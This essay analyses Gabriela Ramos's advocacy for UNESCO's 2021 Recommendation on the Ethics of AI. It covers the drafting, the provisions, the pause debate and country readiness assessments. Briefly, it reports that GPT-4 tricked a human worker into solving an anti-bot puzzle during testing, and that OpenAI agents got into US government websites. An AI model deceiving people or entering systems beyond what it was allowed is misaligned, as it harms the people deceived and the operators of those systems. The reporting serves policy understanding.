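# Gabriela Ramos's talks and interviews on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

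## Ramos, UNESCO and the text adopted in 2021

Gabriela Ramos is a Mexican economist and diplomat who took charge of social and human sciences at UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, in 2020. As Assistant Director-General, she oversaw work on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation) and became its main public advocate. The Recommendation is a statement of ethical standards for AI that UNESCO's 193 Member States adopted in November 2021. It is not a treaty, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it.

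She came to the subject from economic diplomacy. At the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, she was chief of staff and "sherpa" to the G20 and G7, negotiating for the organisation ahead of the leaders' summits. According to *Gabriela Ramos*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile page, her OECD work covered the global financial crisis, tax transparency and climate commitments. Mexico nominated her for Director-General of UNESCO in 2025 and later withdrew the candidacy. She is now a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and a research affiliate of the Oxford initiative. Since 2024 she has also co-chaired the Task Force on Inequalities and Social Financial Disclosure, which works on corporate transparency.

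The Oxford profile says Ramos "spearheaded" the adoption of the Recommendation. The World Economic Forum's *Gabriela Ramos* uses the more modest "overseen", which fits the drafting record better.

### The drafting, 2019–2021

UNESCO had started work on the Recommendation before Ramos arrived. Its advisory commission on the ethics of science, COMEST, produced a preliminary study in 2019. In November of that year the General Conference, where every Member State sits, gave the Director-General two years to prepare a recommendation. UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* describes what followed. In March 2020 the Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 experts, who elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem as their chair. They worked online because of the pandemic, and after about six weeks they had a complete text, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15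 May.

Ramos appears to have taken up her post that July, the month given in the career listing in The Org's *Gabriela Ramos*. She was at work by 29 July, when she moderated a meeting at which 37 UN bodies discussed the experts' draft. India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI* reported that she hoped for a "compass to rebuild the rule of law for the digital world" and warned that governments would need help turning it into legislation.

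Between June and August, a public online consultation drew more than 800 responses, and roughly a thousand people joined regional meetings and workshops. Together they produced more than 50,000 comments. The experts rewrote their text using these comments, and UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) went to governments in September.

Forty-eight governments sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff incorporated over the winter, and negotiations opened in April 2021. The fullest record of them is UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). Delegates came from 102 Member States, and the United States, then outside UNESCO, attended as an observer. The first week-long session covered very little of the text, so delegates met on twelve more days between sessions and spent more than forty hours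 on over 300 amendments. They approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June. The General Conference adopted it by acclamation, without a counted vote, on 23 November.

Comparing the versions shows which provisions were there before Ramos. The numbers in the table are paragraph numbers.

| Provision | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text |
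|---|---|---|---|
| No legal personality for AI | 94 | 68 | 68 |
| Impact assessment of AI systems | 95 | 50–53 | 50–53 |
| Redress for harm | 97 | 56 | 55 |
| Human decision in matters of life and death | absent | 26 | 26 and 36 |
| Assessment of countries' readiness | absent | 49 | 49 |
| Separate policy area on gender | absent | area 6 | area 6 |
| Sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance | absent | absent | 26 |
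| Application "on a voluntary basis" | absent | absent | preamble |

The experts' first version already covered legal personality, impact assessment and redress. The other provisions were added while Ramos was in office, but that does not mean she wrote them. According to a note on the September draft, the Assistant Director-General supported the experts, who did the revising. The drafts do not establish whether she influenced the new policy area on gender, a subject she has worked on for much of her career. The May version already had scattered clauses on women in AI.

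Ramos's part in the negotiation is clearer, though it was small. Russia objected to two planned tools, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which assesses how prepared a country is to govern AI, and the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), which examines a single AI system. Its delegates argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and that both tools should be available only on request. According to the rapporteur, Ramos, as Assistant Director-General, replied that practical tools of this kind were part of UNESCO's mandate and that it had provided them for earlier agreements. Both tools stayed in the text, for "interested" Member States.

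Between September 2020 and June 2021, some of the wording became stronger and some weaker. The experts' draft gave people "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was making decisions about them. Some governments did not want to add to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and in the adopted text people "should be fully informed" instead. The experts' draft also listed sexual orientation and gender identity among the grounds on which nobody should face discrimination. The agreed list omits both and ends with "any other grounds". The agreed text also dropped a call for states to develop an international legal framework for cooperation on AI.

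Other passages grew stronger. The experts had wanted "a possibility to have a remedy" against unfair algorithmic decisions, and the final wording is "effective remedy". Iran and Russia tried and failed to delete the precedence of human rights from a paragraph on respect for local customs. A new sentence in paragraph 51 says that developers should broadly test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market. The impact-assessment chapter of September 2020 had nothing so direct. This new sentence is the closest the Recommendation comes to the ex-ante assessment (checking for harm before release) that Ramos later argued for.

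### What the Recommendation contains

The adopted text, which has 141 numbered paragraphs (UNESCO, 2021), gives no fixed definition of AI because the drafters expected any definition to become outdated. Paragraph 2 instead describes systems that can process data in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour", usually with some element of reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. Delegates deliberately kept this description broad and struck out a word that might have narrowed it. The ethical duties apply throughout a system's "life cycle", from research to dismantling, and fall on every "AI actor", meaning anyone involved at any stage, including both the company that builds a system and a ministry that buys it.

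The rest is built in layers. At the top are four values:

- human rights and human dignity
- a flourishing environment
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Ten principles turn these into something closer to rules:

- proportionality and doing no harm
- safety and security
- fairness and non-discrimination
- sustainability
- privacy and data protection
- human oversight and determination
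- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- public awareness and literacy
- governance that involves many parties and adapts over time

The principles can conflict, for example when publishing how a system works would expose personal data. Under paragraph 11, governments should then consider the particular case, and any limit they place on a human right must have a basis in law and be proportionate.

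The instructions to governments take up most of the document and cover eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment; governance; data policy; development and international cooperation; the environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; the economy and labour; and health and social well-being.

Four provisions come up again and again in discussion of the Recommendation, and their exact wording matters.

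Paragraph 26 of the Recommendation says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly. The adoption announcement in India Education Diary, *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, overstated this provision by presenting it as an explicit ban. "Should" is advisory, and the text defines neither practice, so a government can claim that its own programme is something else. Global Partners Digital (2021), a digital rights organisation, welcomed the sentence but found ambiguous and undefined terms in the final text. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the states that agreed to it include some known to practise such surveillance.

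Paragraph 26 of the Recommendation calls for "final human determination" where a decision may involve life and death or would be hard to reverse. Paragraph 36 adds that, "as a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. That wording leaves room for exceptions, which the text does not list.

A company has legal personality, which means it can own property, sue and bear liability in its own name. Under paragraph 68 of the Recommendation, governments should not extend this status to AI systems, and ultimate responsibility should always lie with a person or an existing legal entity. Otherwise a firm might leave the liability with its software, which has no assets to pay with. Support among the delegates was strong, but Japan asked the rapporteur to note that there was no international consensus and that the question should be left open.

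**Redress.** Under paragraph 55, governments should ensure that harm caused by AI systems is investigated and redressed, through "strong enforcement mechanisms" and remedies that companies and public bodies provide.

### An example: screening welfare claims

Suppose a ministry wants software that scores housing benefit claims and passes the suspicious ones to investigators. The Recommendation covers this case, because paragraph 62 lists welfare among the uses of AI that are sensitive for human rights.

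Under paragraph 57, the ministry should first ask openly whether to use AI here at all. If the software would breach the country's human rights obligations, the government should prohibit it. If the project goes ahead, the principle of proportionality requires a method with "rigorous scientific foundations". A model that flags claimants because of where they live, based on an unchecked correlation, would not meet that standard.

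The ministry should then carry out the impact assessment described in paragraphs 50 to 53. It should assess how the software could affect people in vulnerable situations, bring in outside reviewers, involve citizens and, where appropriate, publish the results. The assessment should also cover privacy, since benefit files hold income, health and family details. The duty in paragraph 51 to test the software before release, under real conditions if necessary, also applies because a wrong score could cause someone to lose their home.

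Once the software is running, the principle of fairness requires reasonable efforts to keep it from reproducing discrimination. In practice, the ministry would have to compare how often the software wrongly flags claimants from different groups. Independent authorities should monitor the wider social and economic effects.

Under paragraph 38, a ministry that stops a claimant's payment should tell her that an algorithm played a part, let her see the reasons, and let her put her case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. Losing rent money is neither temporary nor low-risk, so under paragraph 40 the explanation has to be meaningful, and a risk score alone would not be enough. The ministry cannot answer that the computer decided, because people and institutions remain responsible. If the decision was wrong, paragraph 55 calls for redress.

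This list is fairly demanding, but it has gaps that would matter to a claimant. The Recommendation sets no maximum error rate and no deadline for the review, and it leaves open whether payments continue in the meantime. She also couldn't take the ministry to court on the strength of the Recommendation alone, because she would need a national law to do so.

### Recommendations and conventions

Under UNESCO's Constitution, the General Conference can put two kinds of instrument to Member States. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority, and states do not ratify it. It sets out principles and norms that governments are invited to incorporate into their own law and policy. Lawyers call such standards soft law because states endorse them but cannot be compelled to follow them. Both kinds of instrument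 go through similar preparation, and UNESCO sent its *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021) to governments under rules of procedure that cover both.

Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis", and the other delegates accepted them, although several thought they went without saying. In at least two places, governments accepted stronger wording because the Recommendation did not bind them. When Russia and Iran tried to tie a paragraph on open data to domestic legislation, a large majority refused, partly because the text was non-binding anyway. Delegates also declined to weaken the passage on business much further, since the paragraph before it now included the word "voluntary".

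The obligations that come with adoption are procedural. Under UNESCO's Constitution, each Member State has to submit a recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the session that adopted it. It also has to report to UNESCO on the action it has taken, though a report that it has done nothing meets this duty. Azoulay said at the time, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, that UNESCO would ask states to report "regularly on their progress and practices". Under paragraph 131, governments should also monitor and evaluate their own AI ethics policies "credibly and transparently", but according to their own conditions and governing structures.

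## What Ramos argued in talks and interviews, 2020–2024

Governments were free to ignore the Recommendation, so Ramos spent much of her time after 2021 persuading them to use it. She made her case most fully in two articles. She wrote the first with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist who founded a public-policy institute at University College London. Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers, published it on 26 December 2022. The second, Ramos's *Governing GenAI for all and for good* (2023), appeared in the journal Development Cooperation Review with the note "Views are personal", although much of it presents UNESCO's position. In talks and interviews she mostly repeated these arguments, sometimes adding useful detail about how the rules would work.

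### Why she wanted governments to step in

Ramos's case begins with discrimination. AI systems learn from records of past decisions, so if a lender turned down women more often than men with the same income, a system trained on its files can learn to do the same. In an undated interview with Research Professional News, *UN science agency proposes strict ethical guidelines*, Ramos spoke of "thousands of examples" of harm from AI developed without ethical safeguards, including severe gender bias. In *AI in the Common Interest*, she and Mazzucato gave more specific examples: an experiment in which machine-learning robots behaved in racist and sexist ways, welfare algorithms that may discriminate against families in real need, and governments that use facial recognition to watch political dissidents.

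A government that tracks dissidents is misusing the technology on purpose, and better data would only make the tracking more accurate. Ramos's general claim is about unintended problems. In an interview with Caty Arévalo of the Spanish news agency EFE on 5 February 2024, she said that AI was not, on the whole, making societies fairer. She said these tools generally reproduce known biases because of the data, the algorithms and the way developers train them.

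She put much of the blame on who builds the systems. In the same interview she said that a small group of multinationals develop the technology, mostly in the United States and China, and that women make up barely 20% of the workforce. The link is plausible, but she did not show how much of the bias it explains. A team with equal numbers of men and women would get the same biased model from the same lending files unless somebody thought to check. If the data are the main cause, testing the results will do more good than changing who gets hired. (Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that supported UNESCO's AI work, also warned about power in the hands of similar people in UNESCO's *From reactive to proactive* (2025). Ramos was the interviewer on that podcast, and the views are Dhar's.)

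On whether companies could fix these problems themselves, Ramos granted that some had adopted serious principles, but said that most had not, and that commercial and geopolitical competition usually outweighed principles. She and Mazzucato wrote that when governments leave a market alone, taxpayers pay for the rescue afterwards, as they did in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. They added that nobody knows whether a rescue would work with AI.

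Ramos's favourite example was ChatGPT. At the Guanajuato International Film Festival in Mexico, she complained that OpenAI had launched it without establishing whether it was secure (Márquez, 2023, *Gabriela Ramos, Unesco*). That is too sweeping as a description of the industry, because by then OpenAI had published a document on the risks of its later model GPT-4, including a test in which the model tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. But OpenAI had decided for itself whether those results were good enough for a release, and Ramos's objection also applies to that decision.

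Ramos concluded that governments should set the rules for AI and that human rights should be the measure. "The question is not should it be regulated, but how," she told the film festival. She asked who would answer for the social effects of a film that AI had made without a human director, and she warned that such films could use the work of actors and producers without their consent. At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2024, she said she wanted people to ask whether AI enhances human rights, avoids discrimination, and helps with the environmental transition. She also praised the technology, saying "AI is amazing" in the same conversation, GZERO Media's *Protecting science from rising populism is critical, says UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos*, which GZERO presented in partnership with Microsoft.

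Giving governments more control over AI will not always protect people's rights, since by Ramos's own account some governments use it for mass surveillance. She only partly addressed this problem. In the 2023 article, she wanted AI to be a matter for the state rather than for whichever government is in office, and she favoured independent regulators. These safeguards would help in a country with working courts and a free press but would do much less to protect the dissidents in her example.

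### Her figures

Ramos often used statistics, and some of them changed meaning between appearances. In December 2022, she and Mazzucato wrote that China and the United States accounted for 80% of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021. She repeated this in Guanajuato. In the EFE interview, however, the claim was that more than 80% of AI technologies came from the two countries. The investment figure supports her point about concentrated money, but it doesn't show where the technology comes from, since a country can produce good research or widely used free software with little private money. It also leaves out public funding, which the 2022 article describes as massive.

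Her figure for public procurement, meaning everything governments buy, has a similar problem. She told EFE that procurement usually amounts to 12% of a country's GDP. Two years later, in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, she gave roughly 13% and limited it to OECD countries. The narrower claim is safer because the OECD's members are mostly wealthy, unlike UNESCO's 194 Member States as a whole. Both figures include roads, medicines and school meals. Only a small part of that money buys software, so governments have less leverage over AI companies than 12% of GDP suggests.

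The 2023 article also gives two counts of the countries acting on the Recommendation. Near the beginning, it gives "nearly 30" as the number that have begun using it to enact national laws. Later, it gives "more than 30" as the number working with UNESCO on checks and balances. The difference in what is being counted matters more than the difference in number, since a ministry can work with UNESCO for years without a law resulting.

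Márquez reports Ramos as saying in Guanajuato that AI had grown by 27% a year, without specifying whether this meant investment, sales or the number of users, so the figure is hard to use.

### What she proposed

Of her four practical proposals, Ramos returned most often to testing before release. In 2023 she wrote that AI, "like any other major product", should pass tests of safety and trustworthiness before it reaches the market. She told EFE that someone with no connection to the team that built the system should do the testing. These "new eyes" would question the assumptions behind the algorithm and check whether it respects privacy and whether the data represent the population. This goes further than the Recommendation's sentence on testing, which leaves the work to the developers.

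An outsider could do all this for a system with one job, such as scoring benefit claims, by comparing the training records with actual claimants and running the software on sample cases. A chatbot is harder to check because people use it for homework, medical questions, legal letters and much else, so it is not obvious which population its data should represent. Ramos recognised that the range of uses made these models riskier, but she did not explain how a reviewer should choose what to test.

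Her second proposal, procurement, needs fewer new institutions. A ministry writes its conditions into a tender, and companies that don't meet them can't bid. If the contract is valuable enough, a company may change the product for its other customers too. Ramos told EFE that governments cannot supervise every developer, but they can refuse to buy systems that discriminate against women or the poor. By 2026 she had added conditions on where suppliers store data, how people can challenge harmful decisions, and safety tests for high-risk systems.

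Purchasing rules don't apply to systems that governments don't buy, and a small country may have little bargaining power with a large supplier. Ramos and Mazzucato also complained that governments had outsourced so much that they were losing the ability to do things themselves. A ministry whose staff can't judge software can't enforce conditions on it, which is why both articles call for spending on public-sector skills.

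The third proposal was to keep records. Ramos told EFE that when something goes wrong, there should be a kind of "black box" that shows which data and algorithms went into the tool. She meant something like an aircraft's flight recorder, though in AI the phrase usually means a system whose workings nobody can see. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a flight recorder stores what happened on a particular flight, whereas her record would describe how developers built the system. To find out why an algorithm stopped one woman's rent payment, an investigator would also need to know what information it received about her and what it produced. With a large language model, even that may not be enough, since the developers often can't explain a particular answer.

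Finally, she suggested that governments consider licensing AI. She proposed giving more power to data protection authorities, or strengthening or creating independent agencies that would "assess and licence" AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States. A company has to show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The important feature of this system is that the burden of proof falls on the company rather than the regulator.

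The idea had support inside the industry, and Ramos cited Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Perhaps that support should have worried her more, because large companies can afford lawyers and long approval procedures more easily than small ones, so licensing might strengthen the few firms whose dominance she criticized. The article does not discuss this. Drugs are also easier to license than foundation models, because each application is for a specific disease and the trial measures whether patients get better.

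Three years later the United States still had no such agency. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) urged Congress to create an expert regulator in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic shows how far the debate was from an FDA for AI. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to a Politico report quoted by Merchant (2026) in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. A model could go on sale unless the government showed a danger on this scale. Most of the harms Ramos talked about, such as a biased benefits system, would fall well below the threshold.

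### The dispute over a pause

In the 2023 article, Ramos disagrees most directly with people who wanted to pause training of the largest models. The best-known call for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter has collected more than 31,000 signatures.

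The letter argued that AI companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Such systems might flood the public with propaganda, take over most jobs, and eventually outnumber and replace human beings. The letter argued that developers should build more powerful systems only when they had good reason to believe that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger reasons needed for larger potential effects. It said that companies did not yet have such reasons and should stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, using the time to agree on safety protocols that independent experts would audit. If companies refused, the letter urged governments to impose a moratorium.

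Ramos replied, "We do not need a pause." She said governments should instead redouble their efforts to shape the technology, and that UNESCO's framework already provided the necessary guarantees for the most advanced models. She attributed the calls for a pause to "tech industry leaders", which was only partly right. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and that more than 1,500 professors had signed it.

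The two sides disagreed about whether training should continue while governments got ready, but they agreed on more than her reply suggests. The letter also called for new regulators, outside audits, certification and liability for harm, all of which a government could have adopted together with a pause. The institute noted with some satisfaction that the organization had used the letter to press countries to act faster on UNESCO's principles.

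Ramos did not show that a pause was unnecessary, because she argued neither that training larger models was safe in the meantime nor that the rules would arrive in time. In the same article she described the gap between regulators and the market as "significant", which is a reason to want more time. She also proposed testing products before they go on sale, but the letter was about training, and a company can lose control of a model or have it stolen before there is any product to test.

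Ramos could have made a better argument. The institute admitted that the governance work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so a six-month pause would have ended with most of that work undone, and the effort spent on securing the pause might have gone into the laws themselves. The institute argued that a pause would help to build the political will. But the pause would also have left existing products alone, and these were causing the harms that concerned Ramos most. Read this way, her position is a reasonable judgement about priorities, but it doesn't address the worry about more powerful systems.

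Ramos then addressed the claim that AI can't be regulated because, if large companies hold back, others will fill the gap. She wrote that people used to make the same claim about chemical and biological weapons, and that regulation has "generally worked for them". This is a fair reply to fatalism, since governments can restrain a dangerous technology even though some of them cheat. But the treaties on those weapons bind their members and forbid development and production outright, and the chemical weapons treaty also has an inspectorate. If the comparison holds, it supports a binding ban on some kinds of AI work, which is closer to the letter's proposal than to a voluntary set of standards. Verification would also be harder for AI because computer chips, unlike nerve gas, are widely used in ordinary business.

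Neither the 2022 article nor the 2023 one discusses human extinction, or an AI system that people can no longer stop. The closest passage cites an observation from The Economist that developers are often surprised by the power of what they have made, and Ramos used it to argue for early regulation and testing. In the EFE and Paris interviews, she discussed only inequality, rights and the environment. She left out the extreme risks without arguing that they were unreal, so she rejected the pause without addressing the main reason for it.

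Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the UN's advisory body on AI, did address it in a December 2023 interview with UN News, *The UN’s role in setting international rules on AI*. She called a pause "a little bit naive" and said the real existential risk was people going mad because they could no longer believe what they saw or read. She gave no evidence that the other danger was small.

Support for a pause continued after the letter. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place, and 57% wanted immediate federal regulation, so some must have wanted both.

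### Her articles of 2026

Ramos returned to the subject in the spring of 2026, after leaving UNESCO, in response to a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department. The department had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic insisted that the military not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Ramos argued that if a private company has to insist on basic ethical limits, the public institutions that should do so have failed.

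Her proposals had become firmer. She wanted laws never to grant AI systems legal personality, and to prohibit mass surveillance, political manipulation and taking data without consent. She compared high-risk AI with medicines and bridges, which must meet safety standards before use. She also warned of countries "losing control" over how others use technology, but the article does not discuss AI systems escaping human control.

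In 2023 Ramos wrote that the era of light-touch self-regulation was "ending for good". In the United States this proved wrong, at least for now. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on 29 September at which AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment, which President Trump also signed. It left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator, so loss of control, which Ramos had not addressed in 2023, was by then also a practical problem.

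The Business Times of Singapore published her next article on 12 November. Its title protests against technology companies deciding "unilaterally which AI risks the public will bear". This restates, in terms of risk, the question she and Mazzucato had asked four years earlier, "Who is in charge here?" The accompanying photograph of Elon Musk is captioned with the complaint that he and the largest technology companies pay nowhere near their fair share of taxes.

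Later that month, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Smaller-scale research continued. This was much less than the 2023 letter had asked for, because only one company was acting and the delay was shorter. It also fits awkwardly with Ramos's position, because she had rejected a pause and had argued that the public should not have to rely on a company's good intentions, even when the company is being careful.

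## Country assessments and the Global Forum: what the records show

Ramos did not want the public to depend on companies' good intentions, but governments can protect people only if they have the laws and staff to do it. UNESCO uses the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to find out whether they do. In her foreword to the manual, *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), Ramos promised that each assessment would lead to a country report and a roadmap.

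### How an assessment works

A government can request an assessment, or UNESCO's offices can propose a country. UNESCO first seeks support from senior politicians, since the assessment team will need access to ministries and their data. It then sets up a national team of its own staff and, ideally, officials from several ministries, academics, and people from civil society and business. A consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and compiles the answers.

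At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and everyone agrees on a work plan. The team fills in the questionnaire, with an optional workshop halfway through to deal with missing data. Towards the end, it presents a draft report to a wider group for comment. UNESCO publishes the final report with a roadmap, which it designs in consultation with the government. The country can choose to repeat the exercise later to measure its progress.

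The questionnaire starts with general questions, such as whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. The rest covers five dimensions.

| Dimension | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Legal | Does the national AI strategy have a budget? Do officials need special approval before they buy AI? |
| Social and cultural | How large is the gender gap in internet use? Are there data for training AI in indigenous languages? |
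| Scientific and educational | How many publications on AI ethics does the country produce per head? Do schools teach the ethics of AI along with the technical side? |
| Economic | What share of job advertisements ask for AI skills? Is there a plan for workers affected by automation? |
| Technical | What share of the population has electricity? How far away is the nearest data centre? |

Many of the numbers come from existing databases, and some are strange choices. The manual measures AI talent partly by the number of Kaggle grandmasters per head. Grandmaster is the top rank on Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions. A country's cybersecurity score comes from Comparitech, a consumer website.

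For laws and policies, the team records whether one exists, what it contains and, in most cases, whether anyone has assessed how well it works. That last question is a good one, but the team only has to report evaluations that others have done, and can answer "no" if there are none. Surprisingly, none of the questions covers whether the government uses AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, the two practices that paragraph 26 of the Recommendation rejects.

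### The tool for a single system

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (EIA, 2023) covers both practices, because one of its opening checks is that nobody will use the system for either. It is mainly for officials who buy AI. They should start it while deciding whether they need AI at all, use it to choose a supplier and write the contract, and return to it regularly once the system is running.

In the earlier example of the ministry that wants software to screen housing benefit claims, a RAM team would ask whether the country has a data protection law, rules for buying AI and a way for people to get redress. A country could do well on the RAM and still buy bad software. With the EIA, the ministry would describe this particular software, including whether claimants can opt out of its results or challenge them, and whether the supplier built it on an existing model such as ChatGPT. It would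 then go through the Recommendation's principles one at a time, listing possible harms and what it will do about them.

Ramos told EFE that people with no connection to the developers should assess a system before release. The EIA does not meet that standard. The buyer fills it in and can send questions it can't answer to the companies bidding for the contract. Their replies may count in the choice of supplier, which gives the bidders a reason to describe their own products favorably. Outsiders could spot some of the resulting bias if they saw the answers. Ramos's foreword names transparency as one of the tool's two goals, but the manual only encourages government bodies to publish the completed form.

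### Mexico's report

In July 2024, UNESCO released *México Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial*, its assessment of Ramos's own country. The request came from the National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA), a group launched in the Mexican Senate the year before, not from the presidential office in charge of digital strategy. The research organisation Centro-i carried out the work. More than 250 people and organisations contributed through 18 discussion groups, which included legislators, officials, companies and academics.

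The main finding was that Mexico had no national AI strategy. It had started on one in 2018, earlier than its neighbours, but then lost momentum. The government's digital strategy for 2021–2024 left AI out and dealt largely with saving money on federal computing. AI had no budget line, and the share of federal spending on public programmes and services that went to digital equipment had fallen from 0.69% in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023. Twenty of the 32 states had no digital policy of their own.

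Ramos was fairly blunt in her prologue, writing that Mexico had moved away from its leading position while countries at a similar level of development had advanced. She also quoted Mexico's score for vision and institutions in the Latin American AI Index, 2.78 out of 100 against a regional average of 33.68. UNESCO supports that index, so the score is not a fully independent check on UNESCO's own assessment.

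The other figures are mixed. In 2022, 78% of people aged six or over used the internet, but in 2021 only 29% of primary schools had internet access for teaching. Fixed broadband was about half as fast as the OECD average. Women made up 32% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Venture capital investment in AI was $266 million in 2022 and $150 million in the first nine months of 2023.

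Mexico did best on law. Its legislation on access to public information ranked second among 138 countries, although the assessors said open government had not become a reality. They also found that, although the Supreme Court had ruled that freedom of expression does not protect hate speech, there was no legal procedure for getting it taken down outside radio and television.

Figures like these can mislead when quoted outside the report. In slides for a 2025 forum, SECIHTI, Mexico's science ministry, cited UNESCO for a drop of 46 places in an index of governments' readiness for AI. Mexico did fall from 22nd in 2017 to 68th in 2023, but the index grew from 35 countries to 193, so many of the countries ahead of it in 2023 weren't in the first list. Better evidence of decline, also in UNESCO's report, is that all 13 countries ranked below Mexico in 2017 had since overtaken it.

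The assessors made 24 main recommendations and put them in order. They said Mexico should first map who develops and uses AI and how they affect one another, then work out which laws apply and which are missing, then design the institutions, and finally issue a national strategy. More specific proposals included a single digital identity system under an independent body, retraining for workers and an analysis of AI's effects on election campaigns. The assessors recommended only that the government "consider" banning the most dangerous systems, as the European Union does.

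The summary table of recommendations lists no deadlines or responsible ministries. Starting with a map is defensible, since the assessors warned that just adding the words "artificial intelligence" to existing laws might achieve nothing. But a reluctant government could also use that step to delay regulation.

### What happened afterwards in Mexico

Much of the plan relied on two autonomous bodies, the data protection and transparency institute (INAI) and the telecommunications regulator (IFT). The report counted such bodies among Mexico's strengths and suggested the IFT as one possible authority for AI. In late 2024 Congress voted to abolish both, and their work passed to bodies under the executive. The government also created an Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *Evaluación del estado de preparación de la inteligencia artificial*,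 the agency's main objective is to digitise procedures that people now have to carry out in person, whereas the report had recommended an AI authority with technical and managerial autonomy.

Mexico fell from fifth place to sixth in the next edition of the regional index, summarised in ILIA's *Ficha Mexico* (2024). Its score for vision and institutions fell from 2.78 to 0, while its score for regulation rose from 50 to 69.56. That edition appeared within months of UNESCO's report, too soon to show how the government had responded. The science ministry's slides are better evidence, because in 2025 they still listed the lack of a national AI strategy as a current problem.

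UNESCO's office in Mexico published *Hoja de ruta hacia el desarrollo e implementación ética* (2024), a roadmap for the ethical use of AI in the state of Guanajuato, where Ramos had spoken at the film festival.

### Chile

Chile was the first country to finish the RAM, and its government made more use of the results. ILIA's *RAM Methodology* describes how the assessment was done. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked directly with the science ministry. A commission of several ministries answered the questionnaire, and about 300 people took part in workshops across six regions. The process took less than a year.

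When UNESCO launched the report, it praised Chile's fast internet and the growth in venture capital for AI start-ups, from $4 million in 2018 to $91 million in 2020. The weaknesses included unequal access to high-speed fixed networks, which reached 70% in urban areas and 10% in rural ones, and low public spending on research, at 0.34% of GDP. UNESCO recommended stronger data protection and cybersecurity laws, AI strategies for municipalities, and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision. The launch announcement also repeated Ramos's comment on the 2023 open letter, that this was a time for action, not pauses.

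In May 2024 the government presented an updated national AI policy that, according to ILIA's article, incorporated all of the recommendations. It also sent Congress a bill that sorts AI systems by risk and is based partly on the assessment's findings. The science minister, the consultant and a UNESCO coordinator make this case in the article, and all three had a stake in the assessment's success, but the revised policy and the bill are concrete results.

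Not all of this was due to the RAM. Chile was already revising its AI policy, and UNESCO's task was to advise on the revision, so the science ministry could work the recommendations into it as soon as they arrived. In Mexico, a group based in the legislature requested the assessment shortly before a change of president, and there was no strategy to revise. Two countries are too few to be sure, but they suggest that an assessment helps most when the ministry responsible for acting on it has asked for it.

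Ramos's prologue for Mexico and the announcement for Chile use almost the same sentence to describe each country's report, which they say presents a "fundamentally optimistic" vision in which ethical regulation and economic growth are fully compatible. That may be true, but the two countries were in such different positions that this was evidently UNESCO's general message.

### Counting the countries

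Later figures are higher than the roughly 30 countries Ramos cited in 2023, but they mostly count countries that have begun an assessment or plan to.

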